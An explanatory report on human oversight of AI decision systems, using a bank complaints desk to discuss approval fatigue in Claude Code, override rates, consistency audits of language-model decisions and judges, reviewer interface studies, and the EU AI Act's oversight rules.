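Software agents can ask for approval even more often than hospital software issues warnings. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. The company describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure alone does not establish this, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

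Users can also let the agent run without asking and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how this changes as users gain experience. A turn here is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
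| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. But the company acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, so the users who remain would be more trusting.

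Users sometimes interrupt an AI agent for reasons other than correcting a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds (5%). A bank that counted every interruption as a caught error would greatly overestimate how many errors its staff caught.

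Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and can step in before the action takes effect. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. This matters less in programming, where the user can test the code afterwards and often undo the changes. Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A complaints desk routinely sends letters to customers, so its reviewers would need to approve more of the agent's actions in advance.

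Among the actions of those other companies' agents, 87% on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### When the agent stops to ask

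Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stopped.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
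| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were about a vague or incomplete request, though stops to offer a choice between approaches may also depend on what the user wants. Many of the others concerned facts or permissions. A complaints agent might likewise stop more often to request a bank statement or a manager's authorisation than to ask what the customer meant.

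Asking more on harder tasks fits the thresholds for asking if harder tasks leave the agent less certain. But the counts do not show whether it asked at the right moments. Anthropic notes that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that features such as a planning mode may have prompted others. Judging the questions would require checking how often the answers changed what the agent did, and how often it went wrong without having asked.

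These figures come only from Anthropic's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have changed a lot since then. Nearly all of the Claude Code sessions involved programming. Anthropic suggests that users may keep approving each step for longer in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

### Reading an override rate

A log can record that someone accepted an output without recording whether anyone read it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 sets of code changes that agents had written and that established projects had accepted in May and June 2026. For 44.3% of them, the hosting site GitHub listed no human reviewer. The programmer who gave the agent its task may still have read those changes, and a listed reviewer may have approved changes without reading them, since approval takes one click.

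A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 complaints and override 20 recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones she overrides | Right ones she overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer, accurate system | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer, weaker system | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

Both logs show an override rate of 2%, so a bank that looked only at the rate could mistake the second row, which automation bias would produce, for the first.

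A separate measure of results helps interpret a change in how often people intervene. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that interventions didn't fall just because people had stopped paying attention. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so this measure was not fully independent of the agent.

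The bank could record how long each file was open and whether the reviewer looked at the bank statement. A file open for four seconds was probably not read, but one open for four minutes may not have been read either. A better test would be to mix 30 settled complaints into the reviewers' queue, each with a recommendation the bank knows is wrong, and make sure that no letters go out for these. If the reviewers override 27 of the 30, a 2% override rate on real complaints is some evidence that the system makes few mistakes. If they override only three, the bank should assume that many of the system's mistakes are reaching customers.

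## Audits of whether similar inputs get the same answer

Auditors can test reviewers by hiding known mistakes in their queue. To test the system itself, they can submit two complaints that deserve the same answer and compare the results. They don't need to know the right answer, but somebody has to decide which complaints deserve the same answer.

### A formula for similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea of treating similar people similarly into a formula. Let d(x, y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how different the cases of two customers, x and y, are. The system M gives each customer a probability of each outcome, written Mx and My, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The system treats similar customers similarly if, for every pair,

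D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

If the only outcomes are a refund and a refusal, D can be the difference between the two customers' chances of a refund. Suppose two customers paid a day late because the same branch closed early, and the difference d between their cases is 0.05. If one has a 90% chance of a refund, the other's chance must be between 85% and 95%. Other versions of the formula, such as the one in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), let the outputs differ by up to a fixed multiple of d. Dwork and colleagues set the multiple at 1, which is just as general because whoever defines d can scale it.

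The formula compares the chances of each result, so it doesn't guarantee that identical inputs get the same answer. If two customers with identical files each have a 50% chance of a $100 refund, the system satisfies the formula even when one gets $100 and the other gets nothing.

A system with no randomness has the opposite problem, because every customer's chance of a refund is 0 or 1 and the formula allows opposite answers only for cases that are as different as possible. Suppose a bank refunds fees on payments up to 24 hours late. Two customers who paid two minutes apart, on either side of that limit, get opposite answers, which breaks the formula unless whoever defines d counts those two minutes as a very large difference.

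So the result depends on who defines d. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also called justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their approach. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) objects that the formula moves the responsibility for fairness from the system to the definition of d. For example, if a bank counts a customer's neighbourhood as a relevant difference, its system can favour some neighbourhoods and still satisfy the formula. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions the alternative of involving a human arbiter. On the complaints desk, a senior colleague could judge whether pairs of files are alike.

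Even an agreed definition of similarity is hard to apply. A desk that receives 200 complaints a day would have 19,900 new pairs to compare daily, even without comparing them with older complaints. The system also has only the customers' files, and two files can be identical only because neither records that one customer's branch closed early.

Auditors can avoid most of these problems by constructing pairs of inputs that should get exactly the same answer. They submit the same complaint twice, reword it without changing the facts, or list the possible answers in a different order. These tests cover repeat consistency and wording consistency, but not similar-case consistency.

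### Why the same complaint can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. If the model gives "refund" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, two runs on the same complaint will give different answers 48% of the time.

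A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier research in which models judging other models' answers repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature one.

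Some variation remains at temperature zero because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the rounded total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains that providers save time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and that the hardware splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same complaint can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times of day. If "refund" and "refuse" are almost tied, this difference can change the recommendation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't choose which batch their request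 joins. In some models, the other requests in the batch can also affect which parts of the model process each token, according to *DiFR* (2025).

The remaining causes are changes in the input. The customer may word the complaint differently, or the bank's software may list the possible answers in a different order. The system may also retrieve different past cases, and such cases swayed models' decisions in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. If the bank stores a similar case on Monday, a customer who complains on Tuesday may get a different answer from one who complained the week before.

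### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, audited almost exactly the kind of decision a complaints desk makes. He took complaints about financial companies from a public US database and had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrite every complaint in 36 styles. The styles imitated writers with every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. He told the models to preserve every fact. The main test used 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 complaints, and Priest registered his main hypotheses before running it.

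Three systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each gave a single answer and judged only their own rewrites. The third system, Jev, gave a probability for each option and judged both sets of rewrites.

Repetition and option order could also change an answer, so Priest measured their effects on Jev as well as that of rewording. The table shows the average shift in Jev's probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change).

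| What differed between the two runs | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| The options were in reverse order | 0.058 |
| A different model had rewritten the complaint, in the same style | 0.091 |
| A different model had rewritten the complaint, in a different style | 0.092 |

Rewording a complaint affected the answers more than reversing the options did, but it hardly mattered whether the two rewrites imitated the same kind of writer. On average, complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous answers, but in the main test no gap between groups in the share awarded money was larger than half a percentage point.

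Decisions on individual complaints were less stable. The last column below is an added calculation. Jev appears twice because Priest set Jev's cutoff for awarding money to match each GPT model's award rate.

| System | Rewrites awarded money | Pairs of rewrites with different decisions about money | Chance that a second rewrite loses if the first wins money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
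| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, matched to GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, matched to GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

The disagreement rate is only 3.8% largely because GPT-4o-mini awarded money to just 8.6% of rewrites, so in most pairs both were refused. If an auditor picks two rewrites of a complaint at random, the first wins money and the second is refused in half of the disagreements, or 1.9% of all pairs. A customer who wins with one wording would therefore be refused with another about 22% of the time (1.9% divided by 8.6%), while a customer who is refused would have won with another only about 2% of the time.

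Priest also checked whether the systems responded to facts. He had GPT-4o-mini write two versions of each of 200 complaints. One version added a documented bank error that cost the customer money, and the other made the problem the customer's own mistake or something the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the first version. Across the three systems, changing the facts altered the average remedy by 49 to 387 times the largest average difference between styles.

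These ratios show that the systems responded to the facts, but they understate the effect of wording on individual customers. If a rewording wins money for one customer and loses it for another, the changes cancel out in the average. The edits to the facts were also drastic, and all pushed in a known direction.

Some of the disagreement may not have come from wording. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again on a later date, 2.8% of its answers changed, so part of its 3.8% disagreement rate may be variation between runs. The rewrites also changed some facts. Two other models checked a sample for changes that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other flagged 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. Excluding every flagged rewrite lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample only from 5.0% to 4.7%.

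The rewrites imitated how groups of people write, and real customers' writing may vary more or less. Priest also had no record of which complaints deserved money, so the audit measures only how often the answers changed. A bank would need other evidence to find out which answers were right.

### Newer models and easy questions

The models in Priest's audit are well behind today's leading ones, which may be less sensitive to wording. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed payment in tokens (here a made-up currency) and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the guaranteed payment to find the amount at which each model switched. They then reworded the question in 37 ways and, separately, added one of 31 sentences that shouldn't affect the choice, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer.

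After the researchers left out the most variable fifth of the results, the switching point moved by less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5. The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but these figures measure variation, so it was the least stable. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models going back to GPT-4, newer and larger models were generally more stable.

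Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected payment and choose the larger number. Here the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, however the question is worded. A calculation like this rarely settles a disputed late fee, so a model that is stable on gambles may be less stable on complaints.

Leading models are also less consistent on easy questions than their average accuracy suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and each got at least one right answer in every group. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average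 fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model, at 92.4%.

Some fall in accuracy is to be expected, because being right every time is harder than being right once. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will be right four times in a row on only 89% of questions. But a model that always fails the same 3% of questions will be right four times in a row on the other 97%. Both models are equally accurate on a single try, but a reviewer could learn to predict only the second one's mistakes.

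Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A complaints system may therefore be more consistent when reading a typed message than a photograph of a receipt.

### When the order of answers is reversed

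Companies also use language models as judges, for example to choose the better of two draft replies to a customer. An auditor can show a judge the same two drafts in both orders and see whether it picks the same one. Norman and colleagues did this with 21 models in spring 2026. They measured position bias, which is how far one position's share of wins is from 50%.

The last column below is an added calculation. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, but if its verdict changes, the same position wins both times. With no ties, the share of verdicts that change is therefore at least twice the position bias, and more than twice if some changes favour the first position and others the second.

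| Judge | Position bias | Smallest possible share of verdicts that change with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were nevertheless among the most repeatable judges, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs. An auditor who only repeated the same comparison would have called them reliable, but a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score on that test.

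A changed verdict is a useful warning, and a contradictory explanation can be too. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where reversing the order did not change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did. The second range is bound to be near 50%, because one of two conflicting verdicts on the same pair must be wrong. The first is more informative because it shows that the judges were wrong on about a third of the pairs where they were consistent.

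An AI system can also be more inconsistent on some kinds of question than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists how often an older judge, GPT-4o-mini, changed its verdict on each of 12 questions. The rate was 28% to 46% on the three coding questions but 0% to 4% on the three knowledge questions. If a complaints system showed a similar pattern, the bank could send the kinds of complaint it judged inconsistently straight to a reviewer.

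### How consistent people are

A bank that rejects a system for being inconsistent will have to rely on people, who are also inconsistent. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested human consistency in 2014 and 2021 by sending some papers to two independent committees. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on 25.9% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021, and that a second round of reviewing in 2021 would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. By the same measure, a rewording would have changed 22% of GPT-4o-mini's awards in Priest's audit and 28% of GPT-5-mini's.

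This comparison favours the models, because the two committees were different people, while Priest compared each model with itself. Different models also disagree. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used several judges to rank ten models on the same prompts. A Gemini judge and two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of the pairs of models in opposite orders.

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 21 bail magistrates in the Houston area decided similar cases, using matched cases from a set of more than 22,000. Magistrates' decisions matched their own in similar cases 76% of the time, but matched other magistrates' only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The defendant's age was one source of disagreement. For defendants aged 24 or under, models of two of the magistrates' decisions differed 94% of the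 time.

The magistrates may have had good reasons for some of the differences, because Manchanda and colleagues could match cases only on recorded facts. Before matching, they removed the decisions that no simple model of the magistrate could explain, about 18% of the total. They read the records for 100 of these, and each involved a mistake on a form, a charge in another county or a detail from the hearing that was missing from the data. Removing such decisions probably made the magistrates look more consistent, though unrecorded facts in the remaining cases probably had the opposite effect.

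Detailed instructions don't always make graders consistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in computing education in which 28 graders shared a marking scheme but agreed barely more than chance would predict. They were also inconsistent when they regraded work they had already marked. However, agreement rates depend heavily on what counts as disagreement. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two researchers comparing research proposals gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but in most of the other comparisons one of them had called a tie.

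Human inconsistency is a fair baseline for judging a system, but it doesn't excuse a faulty one. If ten reviewers have different habits, each habit affects about a tenth of the customers, whereas if a system tends to refuse customers who write informally, that affects every such customer. A bank could compare its reviewers with the system by giving the same 50 settled complaints to two reviewers, and to the system in two different wordings.

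### What the remedies achieved

Fixing the settings is the simplest remedy, but it does not remove all the variation. Ayyagari kept each of four AI judges on one version, set the temperature to zero and ran every comparison ten times. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of prompts, to 9.7%. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts but produced the same top-ranked groups of models every time, because the changes largely averaged out. This averaging helps someone who ranks models, but it does not help a bank customer who gets a single decision.

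Engineers can remove the remaining variation by making the computer add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems with this change gave identical outputs across repeated runs, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for running language models. *DiFR* notes that the guarantee holds only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. A bank that rents its model may not control any of these. A customer who rephrases a complaint could also still get a different answer, even though each version would get the same answer every time it was submitted.

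Voting means running the system several times and using the most common answer. It works well when one answer is much more likely than the others. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of recommending a refund. Two single runs will disagree 18% of the time, but two votes of five runs each will disagree less than 2% of the time. If the chance is 60%, voting lowers disagreement only from 48% to 43%. Voting therefore helps least with close calls, where most of the inconsistency is.

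Combining answers made little difference in Priest's tests. Taking a majority vote over three differently worded versions lowered disagreement about money from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini, which could be due to chance, and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the options lowered disagreement from 3.3% to 3.2%. Voting can help more when the order of the answers is the main problem. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judging each pair in both orders raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%.

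Another approach is to standardise the wording. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 18,000 of the styled complaints in one plain, polite style before the systems decided them. This cut GPT-4o-mini's average gap between education levels by 94% and its gap between socioeconomic levels by 87%, and the systems still responded to facts about as strongly as before. However, two of Jev's gaps reversed direction, and Priest found no clear improvement in the stability of individual decisions for either system. He suggests that a standardised complaint is one more paraphrase, so the decision still depends on the wording the rewrite happens to produce.

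Standardising also creates new risks. At least one of the two checking models flagged 6.5% of the standardised complaints for a factual change that could matter. The new versions were also less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable. Priest therefore recommends giving the standardised version only to the system and keeping the original for the record and human review.

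Developers can also use consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer to different versions of the same input, though Priest did not test this. Such training must also penalise bad decisions, as in the approach of Dwork and colleagues, which minimises the loss from them while requiring similar treatment. If a developer rewarded only agreement between versions, the model could learn to give one answer to everything. Even a more careful method can have side effects. When Lee altered a small model to stop it from abandoning right answers under challenge, the model also corrected far fewer of its wrong ones.

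### Consistent and wrong

A system that refuses every refund claim is perfectly consistent. It also satisfies Dwork and colleagues' formula for similar treatment, because every customer has the same zero chance of a refund. They acknowledge that treating everyone identically always satisfies the formula, so they combine it with a measure of how good the decisions are.

Priest's results show a milder version of this problem. When Jev gave its most probable answer to GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, pairs got different decisions about money 2.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% when Priest set the cutoff to match GPT-4o-mini's rate of awards. The first rule looks more consistent, but a bank could lower its disagreement rate just by paying fewer people, and this rule awarded money less often (6.6% of rewrites compared with 8.6%). Under both rules, a rewrite that was awarded money had about a 19% chance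 of being denied it in another wording.

Systems can also be consistent because they ignore something important. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many leading models treated risky choices as pure arithmetic and responded surprisingly little to details such as legal constraints. A complaints system that ignored the law on late fees would answer very consistently, but it would make the same mistake for every customer the law protects.

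Inconsistent answers can be used to estimate a minimum error rate. If two versions of a complaint contain the same facts and only one answer is right, at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong. GPT-5-mini's decisions about money differed in 6.3% of pairs, so if the rewrites preserved the facts, at least half that share, or about 3% of these decisions, were wrong. The real error rate could be far higher, because this kind of audit cannot detect mistakes that the system makes in every version.

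To detect those mistakes, the bank also needs pairs of complaints that should get different answers. It could take 50 settled complaints and prepare two new versions of each, one with different wording and one with a decisive fact reversed, such as a receipt that shows payment on the due date instead of a day later. A system that refuses every claim would pass the first test on all 50 complaints but fail the second, because it would never change its answer.

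## Interviews, surveys and written rules on what reviewers need

Audits can show how an AI system behaves, but not what its reviewers need to do their job. A bank could ask its reviewers what they need, but they may want things that don't improve their decisions. It could also check what the law requires, but those requirements may not improve decisions either.

### What graders asked for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had 12 people oversee an AI system that marked student tests, then design a better interface for the job. All 12 had marked tests before, half in computer science and half in psychology. They worked in groups of three, and each group met for two sessions of two hours.

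In the first session, participants received a sample solution and 82 student answers on paper, with the AI's marks. They had 20 minutes to check the marks, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking each answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They realised they could not finish this way, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

Participants then discussed checking only some of the answers. One idea was to check unusual answers and those with full marks or none, because participants guessed, with little information about the system, that the AI would do worst there. Another was to look for students who might fail because the AI had been too strict. Some preferred answers that were easy or fun to check. A complaints reviewer who spent her day on the 40 easiest complaints might enjoy it more, but she would miss most of the system's errors if they were in the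 hard ones.

The groups wanted information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, such as confidence scores and accuracy figures. They also wanted to see how it had reached a mark, for example through highlighted passages or a statement of its marking policy. Their designs included ways to sort and group answers, progress bars, and reminders to take a break or finish. Some participants wanted to discuss odd answers with other graders, and one group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing them.

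Two groups also left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, because these drew them back into marking everything. Some participants did not want to correct marks directly either, and one group proposed asking the AI to mark the tests again with new instructions. This might suit someone who checks a sample of an AI's work, but a complaints reviewer who is responsible for each decision needs a direct way to change it.

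### Oversight as a job

Faas and colleagues connect these requests to SMART, a model of job design from organisational psychology. Its name stands for five features of work that affect people's motivation and satisfaction.

| Feature of the work | Meaning | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work is varied and uses different skills | A separate area for borderline answers |
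| Mastery | People know what their task is and how well they are doing | Figures showing how a change affects the marks |
| Autonomous | People have some control over when and how they work | Sorting answers to choose which to check |
| Relational | People have contact with others and see how their work affects them | Adding encouraging comments for students |
| Tolerable | The workload is manageable and duties do not conflict | Removing the accept button, so that overseeing does not turn into marking |

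The researchers used these features to derive 12 points for designers to consider. They argue that oversight depends on motivation as well as on information and controls, because someone who finds the work pointless is unlikely to keep doing it carefully. A reviewer on the complaints desk could be shown a weekly count of customers who got refunds because of her overrides, which would give her both feedback and a reason to keep checking.

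The features can also conflict. Some participants wanted an AI they could talk to like a colleague, and one group drew a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like system may make people rely on it too much. People given more freedom in how they work can become less sure what their job is.

The workshops are evidence of what people want, but they don't show whether it would help them catch errors, because the designs were untested paper mock-ups. For example, one participant said they would "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". This finds errors only if the system tends to be unsure when it is wrong. A reviewer who worked that way would miss the system's confident refusals of customers who pay at a branch.

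### Liking the help and trusting the summary

People can also like a form of help that doesn't improve their results. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles in which they had to clear a path for a red car. One group could press a button for help. A second group set a timer before each puzzle and got help if they made no move for that long. A third group got no help.

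Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent per second and by 5 cents for every move the AI made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus. The help came from a search program that always found the shortest solution.

The button and timer groups performed about equally well, but the timer group viewed the AI more positively, even when they finished with little money. Both groups wasted fewer moves than people without help, but the timer group kept significantly less of their budget than people without help. None of the three groups made significantly more progress on the puzzles overall.

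With 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed small differences in performance. It also provides little evidence about reviewing, since the help was never wrong. But the timer resembles the adjustable thresholds that Horvitz gave LookOut's users, and users can easily predict what it will do because they choose the rule themselves. A complaints desk could let reviewers choose how long the system waits before offering to search the file for them.

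Users can trust a research tool and still want more control over it, according to a survey in *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026). The team built CoSLR, which uses GPT-4o to help researchers find, select and summarise papers for a literature review. It stops for the user's approval of the search, the choice of papers and the final report. The 63 respondents, mostly students and researchers, answered a questionnaire after using CoSLR for about 15 minutes.

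Of the 63 respondents, 22 (35%) rated their trust in the system's summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Yet 69.8% said they would prefer more options for manual intervention, so at least three of those who chose 4 or 5 also wanted more options, and the number may be much higher.

Islam and colleagues stress that these answers describe an attitude. They didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check, and some participants may have taken the question to mean checking beyond the three compulsory approvals. The researchers also didn't measure how good the summaries were, so they can't tell whether the trust was misplaced.

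However, the survey raises the problem that a user can pass each of CoSLR's compulsory checkpoints with a single confirmation, without reading anything. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort, such as opening a cited source, where an error would do the most harm. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but people rated them less favourably than easier designs. A bank that chose its review screen based on reviewers' preferences might therefore reject the one that helped them catch more errors.

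### Microsoft's guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, published in 2019 by Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, gives designers advice on some of these requests. Islam and colleagues cite its recommendations to make a system's limitations explicit and its output easy to correct. Luo and colleagues cite others, including that users should be able to call up and dismiss the system easily, and should have overall controls for what it monitors and how it behaves. Much of this continues advice Horvitz gave in 1999.

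Faas and colleagues compared their findings with this list and similar ones from Google and Apple. All three sets of guidelines recommend adapting a system to the way its users already work. But participants in the workshops redesigned the screen to change their own habits, because their old way of marking was the problem. Adaptation can also make a system harder to predict, as when LookOut changed its behaviour by learning from its user. Faas and colleagues also found that the guidelines largely leave out people's wish for contact with colleagues and with those their decisions affect.

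Banks are not legally required to follow these guidelines, and following them does not prove that their reviewers make better decisions.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made some of this compulsory in its AI Act, which sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists scoring exams, as in the workshops, and scoring loan applicants' credit among its examples of high-risk uses. The overview does not mention complaints about late fees, so the complaints system might not count as high-risk.

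The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the person overseeing the system must be able to do | Example on a complaints desk |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it has no access to call recordings |
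| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training covers the tendency to accept recommendations without checking |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows what a confidence score of 0.9 means |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She refunds a fee that it recommended refusing |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | She halts the five o'clock refunds without leaving any half paid |

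The first item matches what the workshop groups wanted to know about the AI. It is also hard to provide when a system's errors follow no pattern, since players in the assembly-line game barely learned such a system's limitations. Article 14 does not require a system to treat similar cases alike.

It also doesn't mention the reviewer's other options, such as leaving a case undecided or requesting a receipt. A bank's complaints system could let her override every recommendation but not let her pause a case while she waits for evidence. She would then have to guess if the deadline came before the evidence did.

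For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the rules also bar anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and generally must tell people when a system in one of the listed high-risk uses helps to make decisions about them.

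None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set new dates. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

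The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. A company that follows the official standards can presume it meets the corresponding requirements, so for now companies have less guidance on how to show that their oversight works.

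### Green's objection

A right to override is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read the file, doesn't know the subject, or would get into trouble for overriding. Green (2021) goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, arguing that even people who are free to override an algorithm mostly do it badly.

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. He objects that an organisation can escape such a rule by having somebody approve each decision without looking at it. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review, but this helps only those who know about the right and have the means to use it.

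Another 14 documents relied on human discretion. For example, Allegheny County argued that the risk tool for its child-welfare hotline had few if any unintended harmful effects because staff used their own judgement. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges could decide how much weight to give them.

The remaining seven, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, called for "meaningful" oversight. Green finds that none defines the term precisely, but that they suggest the person should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. He replies that judges can already disagree, and that evidence shows they do so in harmful ways.

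His evidence includes a study of London police officers who were supposed to check matches from a live facial recognition system. They judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. He also cites research in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

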